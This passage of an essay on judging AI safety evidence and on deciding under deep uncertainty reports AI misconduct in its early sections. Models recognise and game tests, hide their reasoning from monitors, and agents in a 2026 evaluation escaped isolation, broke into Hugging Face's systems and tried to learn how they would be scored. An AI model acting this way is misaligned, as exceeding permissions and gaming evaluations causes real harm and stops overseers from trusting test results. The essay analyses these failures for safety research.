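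The usual remedy is to test the winner again with a measure that played no part in choosing it. In the bell-curve example, the winner with a score of 3.7 would average about 1.9 on a second test with independent errors, so developers would learn how much of its first score was luck. Chen and colleagues used Petri in this way. They also chose methods using several benchmarks, because they found that methods chosen with only one did not improve behaviour more generally. But the second test has to have different weaknesses from the first, because a model that can recognise both as tests may score 3.7 again.

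### What the incidents of 2026 add

Evidence now comes from the use of models as well as from tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems during limited internal use of a model designed to work on tasks for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of the failures, and the company paused access to the model until it had built new safeguards.

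The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, so the test's safeguards also failed.

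These events are partial observations of the outcome that matters. They show directly, rather than through a benchmark, that large numbers of AI agents can exceed their permissions and cause real harm outside a simulation. But people were able to stop the agents, and the agents were not trying to take over. To use such incidents to estimate the risk of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail, as with the stuck valves in nuclear reactors, but for AI nobody knows what all those safeguards are.

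Judging a company's tests by how many incidents they predicted can be unfair. Developers can fix the problems that tests reveal before release, so the failures that appear in use will mostly be those that the tests missed. Suppose tests reveal 40 kinds of failure and real use reveals another 10. Outsiders know only about the 10 that the tests missed, although the tests caught 40 of the 50 known kinds, or 80%. The true share may be lower, because some failures may not have appeared yet. To judge the tests properly, outsiders would need companies to publish the problems they found before release as well as the incidents.

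OpenAI reports that it developed new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and that when a model improved on these evaluations, it also behaved more safely in actual use. Most safety tests lack such evidence that the proxy and the outcome move together. However, this is only a company's brief account of its own product, and the outcome was everyday misbehaviour. Developers could still collect such comparisons, as Athey and colleagues suggest for studies of job training, to learn which tests predict ordinary failures. The collection's use for catastrophes would depend on comparability, and it could not include any failure after which no more comparisons could be made.

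OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the larger run resumed on 28 August. This is gradual learning in practice. The smaller runs are a good guide to the larger one only if greater capability does not make the resulting system behave differently, which is the assumption Yudkowsky objected to.

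### Risk ratings and safety cases

Developers have to turn this evidence into a decision. One way is to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and rate each model against them, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling such abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* later confirmed that rating.

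A test of ability has a clear advantage over a test of motives, because a system that completes a dangerous task in a realistic test has shown that it can do so. Failure is less conclusive, since testers may have given the system poor instructions or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose. Suppose testers believe there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, and that their test would reveal the ability 70% of the time if present. If the system fails the test, the chance that it has the ability is still 7% (0.2 × 0.3 divided by 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8). A rating of "not dangerous" therefore depends much more than a rating of "dangerous" on a link assumption about how well the test brings out a system's abilities.

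Ratings of an AI system's dangerous abilities cover only part of the overall risk. The system may have no inclination to use those abilities, and its developers may have safeguards against misuse. To rate the overall risk, the developers must combine their estimates of the system's abilities, its motives and the strength of the safeguards. They have no record of catastrophes to check their weighting against, so a rating of "low risk" is a judgement about the evidence, not a measured frequency.

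A *safety case* lets others inspect that judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in dangerous industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems and recommends that their developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. "Safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk, so someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable.

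Carlsmith expects many safety cases in the near future to rest on a system's inability to cause a catastrophe. These cases are easier to support because they don't depend on the system's motives. But a developer that then builds a more capable system may have to argue that it would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. Evaluation awareness undermines this claim more than the claim of inability, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about it. A good record of earlier safety cases would offer little support for it if those cases had all depended on inability.

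The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Suppose a developer concludes that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but reviewers think there is a 2% chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning, and that the risk would be 5% if there is one. The overall risk is then 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.11%. This is 11 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Further tests that reduced the calculated risk to 1 in a million would only lower the total to about 0.10%. The developer would achieve more by asking people who did not work on the argument to look for its weakest assumption.

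Having several supporting arguments helps only if they do not all fail together, as with the three versions of a program. For example, a model that can recognise tests and conceal its reasoning may pass its deception tests and write nothing suspicious. A second AI system with the same blind spots may then approve its behaviour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that even correct research can lead to overconfident safety assessments when people combine it incorrectly.

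A developer may have good reasons to think a model is safe when it answers questions for a few minutes under supervision, but those reasons may not apply when it works alone for days. OpenAI found such a difference when it used its long-running model internally. A safety case should therefore state the conditions under which its link assumptions hold, such as how long the system can run and what it can access, and developers should redo it when those conditions change.

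## Whether weak evidence should still tip a decision

Even a careful safety case may leave a developer with only slight evidence that one measure is better than another. Dickens and DiGiovanni both accept that past success is weak evidence about the far future, but they disagree about whether weak evidence gives us a reason to act. Dickens, at least implicitly, assigns a single probability to each possibility, so for him any net evidence breaks a tie. DiGiovanni thinks our beliefs about the far future are too indefinite for a little more evidence to tip a decision.

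### When a small gain changes nothing

Someone has *imprecise credences* if a set of probability distributions describes her beliefs better than a single one does. Each distribution gives an action an expected value, so the whole set gives a range. Under the maximality rule, she should prefer one action to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the ranking differs between distributions, the actions are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

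Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −5 to +6 depending on which probability distribution we use. We then learn that it has a further benefit worth 0.1 on every distribution. The range is now −4.9 to +6.1, and we still can't say whether the action does more good than harm. Philosophers call a small improvement like this a "mild sweetening". It decides a choice between equally good options, but not between incomparable ones. If a graduate thinks two jobs are equally good, an extra $10 a year from one employer should be enough to decide her choice, so if she still can't choose, she didn't think the jobs were equally good.

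| Value before the gain | Value after a gain of 0.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0.1 | Act |
| −5 to +6 | −4.9 to +6.1 | None |
| −0.05 to +6 | +0.05 to +6.1 | Act |

As the last row shows, weak evidence can tip a decision even for someone with imprecise credences, but only if her range of expected values was already almost entirely on one side of zero.

Two actions can also be comparable when the ranges of their possible effects overlap. Measure A might prevent between 10 and 20 accidents and measure B between 8 and 18, depending on how capable the system turns out to be. If A prevents two more than B at every level of capability, A is better, although we can't say exactly how good either is. Two safety measures for the same system share many unknowns, so comparing them may be easier than estimating the value of either one.

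The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose a result is 1.1 times as likely if a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe as if it raises the risk. Someone who was 50% confident that the measure lowers the risk should become 52.4% confident. Someone whose credences ranged from 20% to 80% should move to a range of about 22% to 81%. To lift the bottom of her original range above 50%, she needs evidence that is more than four times as likely if the measure lowers the risk as if it raises it. Fifteen independent results like the first would be enough, since 1.1¹⁵ is about 4.2.

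Weak evidence can add up, provided we agree which way it points. But a pass might be a sign that the system has learned to recognise tests. An evaluator who is unsure how to interpret passes might use several probability distributions. If some of them treat each pass as 1.3 times as likely when the measure is good as when it isn't, and others treat it as only 0.9 times as likely, fifteen passes could widen her range of probabilities that the measure is good to between 5% and 99.5%, so more testing would leave her less sure what to believe.

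Economists' standard objection to preferences with gaps is that they can lead someone to give up money for nothing. Suppose Anna finds two holidays, A and B, incomparable, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. If she has A and a dollar, she might swap both for B, then swap B for A, and end up with the same holiday and no dollar. DiGiovanni replies that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, because she can see where they lead and refuse one.

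### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Dickens claims that he has no reason to expect an action's unknown benefits to be larger or smaller than its unknown harms, not that the two will turn out to be equal. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to his estimate, and the effects he knows about decide the matter.

This is clearly right in some cases. The philosopher James Joyce imagined an urn full of coins with one black side and one grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability x, the urn contains another that lands grey with probability 1 − x. We know almost nothing about the coin we draw, but the probabilities in each pair average 1/2, so we should be exactly 50% confident that it will land grey. DiGiovanni agreed with this answer in a question session on the EA Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026, *AMA*).

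However, nothing guarantees that the considerations we haven't discovered cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that when we discover a new consideration, we also learn something about the undiscovered ones. A campaigner for the welfare of AI systems who finds one way her campaign could backfire may suspect that there are others. She may also think she has searched harder for problems than for benefits, so the effects she hasn't found are mostly good. DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume that these two arguments are exactly equal in strength.

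Robert Jones, who posted his questions on behalf of the AI model Claude, pressed DiGiovanni on this. DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to think the unknown considerations are unbalanced without knowing what any of them are. Jones accepted this but pointed out that once we have thought of those general reasons, we can weigh them like any others. He asked whether they justify a limited or an unlimited range. This matters because a limited range can be quite wide and still lie entirely above zero.

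DiGiovanni also gives the example of an open letter in favour of pausing AI development, which nearly 34,000 people signed. He imagines someone who has thought hard about a pause and has no idea whether it would raise or lower the risk of extinction. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, he doesn't think she should now favour a pause. Dickens disagrees. If the number grew faster than he had expected, he would count that as evidence. He admits that each new thought about the question would change his opinion more than the extra 6,000 signatures would, but he would act on whatever credence he had when he stopped thinking.

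### A pebble and some dust

In Dickens's own example, Alice has two piles of heavy objects that he can't see, and she asks him which is heavier. She is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right. But she reads from left to right, so she may have started on the left and put more there. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he thinks their expected weights are equal.

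Alice then takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to Dickens. The left pile is now one pebble lighter, but he thinks it is probably the heavier of the two. If one pile has 60 objects and the other 40, all of similar weight, and Alice picks one of the 100 at random, she has a 60% chance of picking from the larger pile. Seeing an object from the left should therefore raise his confidence that the left pile is larger from 50% to 60%, and removing one pebble won't change which pile is heavier.

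A commenter replied that the pebble is too informative to test whether the earlier reasons cancelled out, because it outweighs them. A fair test needs trivial evidence, such as the wind blowing a little dust from pile B onto pile A. Anyone who would bet that B is lighter because of the dust must have treated all the earlier reasons as exactly balanced.

Someone with precise credences can accept this. If she thinks the difference in weight is equally likely to be anything from 50 kilograms one way to 50 kilograms the other, an extra gram on A raises the probability that A is heavier from 50% to 50.001%. Offered a free bet, she should choose A, although the advantage is worth almost nothing. But if eight billion lives depended on a choice with the same odds, choosing the favoured side would save 160,000 more lives in expectation than choosing the other. She would have a strong reason to act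 on a gram of dust, which is why the assumption of cancelling out matters so much for decisions about the far future.

The piles are also unusually well suited to cancelling out. If Alice swapped their names, Dickens would be in almost the same position as before, so it is natural to treat the piles alike. Pausing AI and continuing to develop it are not interchangeable in this way.

Even the inference from the pebble depends on a link assumption. Dickens notes that his inference would change if Alice had picked a pile at random and then taken a pebble from it. He would then learn nothing from her choice of pile about which was larger, only that the left pile had lost a pebble. The same observation can therefore favour either side, depending on how it came about.

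### Intuitions that only need to beat chance

Another argument for acting on weak evidence is that our intuitions only have to be better than a coin toss to be useful. If a person's judgements about the long-run effects of policies are right 51% of the time, following them is better than ignoring them.

DiGiovanni replies that we don't know whether our intuitions are right even 50% of the time. They may respond to things that have little to do with the truth, and we have no reason to think the resulting errors cancel out. For instance, he thinks people give too much weight to the effects they intend and dismiss concerns about side effects as nitpicking. He isn't suggesting that anything misleads our intuitions on purpose. If reasonable estimates of a person's accuracy range from 45% to 60%, we are guessing when we claim that she beats chance.

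One could try to narrow the range by giving more weight to the values that seem most plausible. DiGiovanni answers that those weights would also need a basis, and he doubts that intuitions too vague to give us a single expected value can give us precise weights for all the possible ones. He agrees that an intuition is evidence, but when he adds it to the other evidence, he often finds that the total is still indeterminate.

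Others recommend a wager. Toby Crisford, another entrant in the 2026 competition, describes a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 balls from a box of 100, all of them red. If the gambler began by treating every possible arrangement of red and blue as equally likely, the last ball is still 50% likely to be blue. If he began with Occam's razor, it is over 99% likely to be red. He may have no reason to think either starting point is more correct. But if the first is right, he can never learn anything from what he sees, so he may as well act as if the second is right.

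*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* also recommends betting on our best chance of being right, even when we are immensely uncertain. Nobody can force a radical sceptic to believe in the past or the external world, but we can keep our own beliefs if the sceptic's arguments don't persuade us.

Crisford's gambler loses nothing by his wager, because on the other starting point both bets are equally good. An altruist may have more to lose if she breaks a promise because a weak argument suggests this would improve the far future, since she gives up something whose value she was sure of. DiGiovanni also doubts that the enormous stakes of one theory of rational belief automatically outweigh the reasons we would have under another, since we have no agreed way to compare them. He isn't very confident in this reply and thinks the wager deserves more study.

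### Whether near-term benefits last

So far, the argument has treated unknown long-term effects as a single block that could be good or bad overall. The philosopher Marc Moffett argues in his competition entry that we sometimes know more about these effects than that. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges thought his essay particularly well argued, though less significant for practical decisions.

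Moffett divides the total value of an action into a near-term part, N, and a downstream part, D. For two actions A and B,

$$E(T_A - T_B) = E(N_A - N_B) + E(D_A - D_B)$$

where T is the total. Being unaware of many downstream effects doesn't by itself cut the evidential connection between near-term and total value. DiGiovanni needs the further claim that our evidence can't rule out a downstream difference large enough to reverse the near-term one. If A is better by 3 in the near term and the downstream difference is between −5 and +6, the total is between −2 and +9 and we can't rank the actions. If we could raise the bottom of the downstream range to −2, the total would be between +1 and +9, and A would be better.

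DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness alone is not enough to make his case. He says the case rests on positive arguments that the effects we haven't considered in detail give us weighty reasons on both sides, and that it is unclear how those reasons compare.

Moffett thinks education may be an exception. People who learn to read can learn other things, notice their own mistakes and use their skills in new places, so the benefits tend to build on themselves. People can also use knowledge to do harm, but Moffett argues that even selfish people work to remove the worst harms because they want to stay alive, healthy and secure, while nobody works to remove a benefit just because it is one. If he is right, good effects should last longer than bad ones on average.

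His asymmetry is plausible for harms that fall on people who can do something about them. It is weaker for farmed animals, because the people who could stop their suffering benefit from it, and for future people, who inherit problems that were convenient for their ancestors. Even where the asymmetry holds, we would need some idea of its size to know whether it can prevent a reversal. Still, DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions, so one convincing exception would refute it as a universal claim.

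### Inferring future reversals from past ones

DiGiovanni supports his pessimism about downstream effects with what he calls a *pessimistic induction*. People trying to improve the world have repeatedly discovered considerations that made apparently good actions look bad, so they will probably discover more.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They would probably have missed the value of science and of an earlier industrial revolution, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be making a similar mistake. Ben West finds such examples less compelling than they first appear, partly because studies of how long historical events continue to matter generally find weaker effects than one might expect.

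Tremlett and DiGiovanni give several more recent cases, and a participant in their session added gunpowder.

| Action | Why it seemed good | What may reverse the verdict | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to eat less beef | Fewer cattle suffer | People may eat chickens or fish instead, and many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat | West thinks he read about this in an essay from 2007 |
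| Warning people about advanced AI | More people work on safety | The warnings may have encouraged others to build it | Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "attention hazard" in 2011 |
| Looking for an elixir of eternal life | People would live longer | Alchemists found gunpowder | Someone would probably have found it eventually |

West asked for a case where people went from confident that an action was good to confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni thinks beef may qualify, but he also counts cases where people were very uncertain throughout and only their best guess about whether the action was good changed. He expects most cases involving the far future to be of this second kind, because even people who reject his argument agree that the far future is very uncertain.

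West's main objection is that few new considerations have appeared lately. When he joined the effective altruism movement, people often talked about finding some overlooked cause or crucial consideration. Now he mostly hears more precise versions of the ideas people were discussing in 2016. He remembers someone telling him in 2015 that an organisation working on AI risk was doing more harm than good by drawing attention to the subject. If the warnings did backfire, he thinks people misjudged a risk they already knew about.

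DiGiovanni answers that people had only a *coarse* awareness of the risk. They knew that publicity might backfire, but they may have given this too little weight because they hadn't pictured how it would happen. He is right that underweighting a known risk and overlooking one entirely both matter to someone deciding whether to trust today's verdicts. But the two errors call for different responses, because people can plan research only on risks they have thought of.

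The pessimistic induction is also a track-record argument, and some of the usual doubts apply to it. People remember discoveries that reversed a verdict better than those that confirmed one, so the list of flips needs to be compared with a count of all new considerations. The reference class also matters, since medieval missionaries and present-day AI researchers have little in common. West's quiet decade is hard to interpret. Even if no sign flips had appeared in ten years, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one every three years. If people had also stopped looking, as West suspects some have, the quiet decade would be even weaker evidence that flips are rare.

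DiGiovanni can reply that people overlooked important considerations before because they were examining a very complicated subject with almost no feedback, and that they still are. He also uses this record of oversights only to widen his range of estimates, not to recommend an action, so it doesn't need to carry over as exactly as a record of success would for someone relying on one.

But a record of flips can't do the whole job, as a simple model shows. If n considerations remain undiscovered, and each has an independent chance f of reversing the current verdict, today's verdict will survive if the number of reversals is even. The probability of this is

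$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-2f)^n\right]$$

If ten considerations are still to come and each has a 2% chance of reversing the verdict, today's verdict has an 83% chance of being right in the end. If each has a 15% chance, the figure falls to 51.4%. It stays at or above 50% unless a new consideration is more likely than not to reverse the verdict. Someone with precise credences could therefore accept the whole induction and still act on the 1.4-point margin above 50%. The induction leaves her without guidance only if she already has imprecise credences or has some special reason to expect reversals.

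### Choosing with an unsettled range

Some critics accept imprecise credences but deny that they leave us without guidance. Elliott Thornley makes an argument of this kind. Suppose one probability distribution gives action A an expected value of +10 and action B an expected value of −10, while another reverses the two figures. A third action, C, has an expected value of −1 on both. We can't rank C against A or against B. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both distributions, which is better than C, so we can rule out C without deciding which distribution to believe.

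Aldred and Tremlett include Clifton's comments on the essay. He calls the argument neat but doubts that we can identify many actions like C in practice. Thornley also recommends choosing an action that some distribution ranks as uniquely best, but Clifton thinks such a ranking is very weak support. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other moral views.

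Magnus Vinding objects to the maximality rule because a single dissenting distribution can turn a clear verdict into no verdict. He would allow degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the action valued between −5 and +6, compared with an option worth exactly 0, this gives 0.5/5.5, or 0.09. After the gain of 0.1, it gives 0.11, so a small benefit makes a small difference, as most people would expect.

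Clifton worries that the ends of the range are vague. If −6 to +5 would have been just as reasonable, the midpoint could be −0.5, which would reverse the preference. Vinding's measure is most useful when the midpoint is far enough from zero that small changes to the ends would not change its sign.

### Near-term effects, moral rules and commitments

If DiGiovanni is right, that doesn't imply we should do nothing, because inaction also has unknown long-term effects and so is incomparable with the alternatives too. *The Learning Trap* describes a simulation of three kinds of agent. One has precise credences. The other two have imprecise credences, and when options are incomparable, one of them keeps to the status quo and the other picks freely. DiGiovanni objects that he never recommended keeping to the status quo. For the sake of argument, he grants that agents who explore first and use what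 they learn later would do better if they had enough time, though he thinks the model behind this claim is unrealistic in important ways. He adds that we don't know how much time we have, and that exploring may do harm before the knowledge becomes useful.

One way to choose, called *bracketing*, is to set aside the effects we can't weigh and act on the rest. A donation that protects children from malaria clearly helps those children. If we have no idea whether its effects over the next million years are good or bad overall, the benefit to the children may be enough reason to donate.

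The difficulty is choosing what to set aside. In an essay that shared second place with Vinding's, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially compares the options for each person separately and ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which is better. DiGiovanni finds this approach more plausible than he did, but he doubts that it will give much practical guidance. Malaria donations seem to help some far-future people and harm others, and we still don't know how to weigh the benefits against the harms. Mogensen, the third judge, adds that the answer may depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet.

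Other reasons for action do not depend on total consequences. DiGiovanni mentions rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. A company that has promised regulators it will publish its safety tests has a reason to do so, whether or not it can work out how publication will affect the next thousand years. People can also keep their commitments to family, colleagues and patients without such a calculation.

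These reasons don't automatically justify the plans that people gave up when they lost confidence in long-run estimates. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni considers whether an altruist who no longer relies on total consequences could still justify trying to prevent human extinction. He doubts that the proposed measures would reliably reduce the risk, and thinks their side effects on animals may also count against them. He says he doesn't yet have a fully developed theory of what such an altruist should do.

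He doesn't think our ignorance has to be permanent either. He told West that we could in principle overcome it without observing the value of the far future, if we had enough information about the universe and good enough theories to interpret it. He thinks the standard would be very high, and that much better forecasts of the next few years would not meet it.
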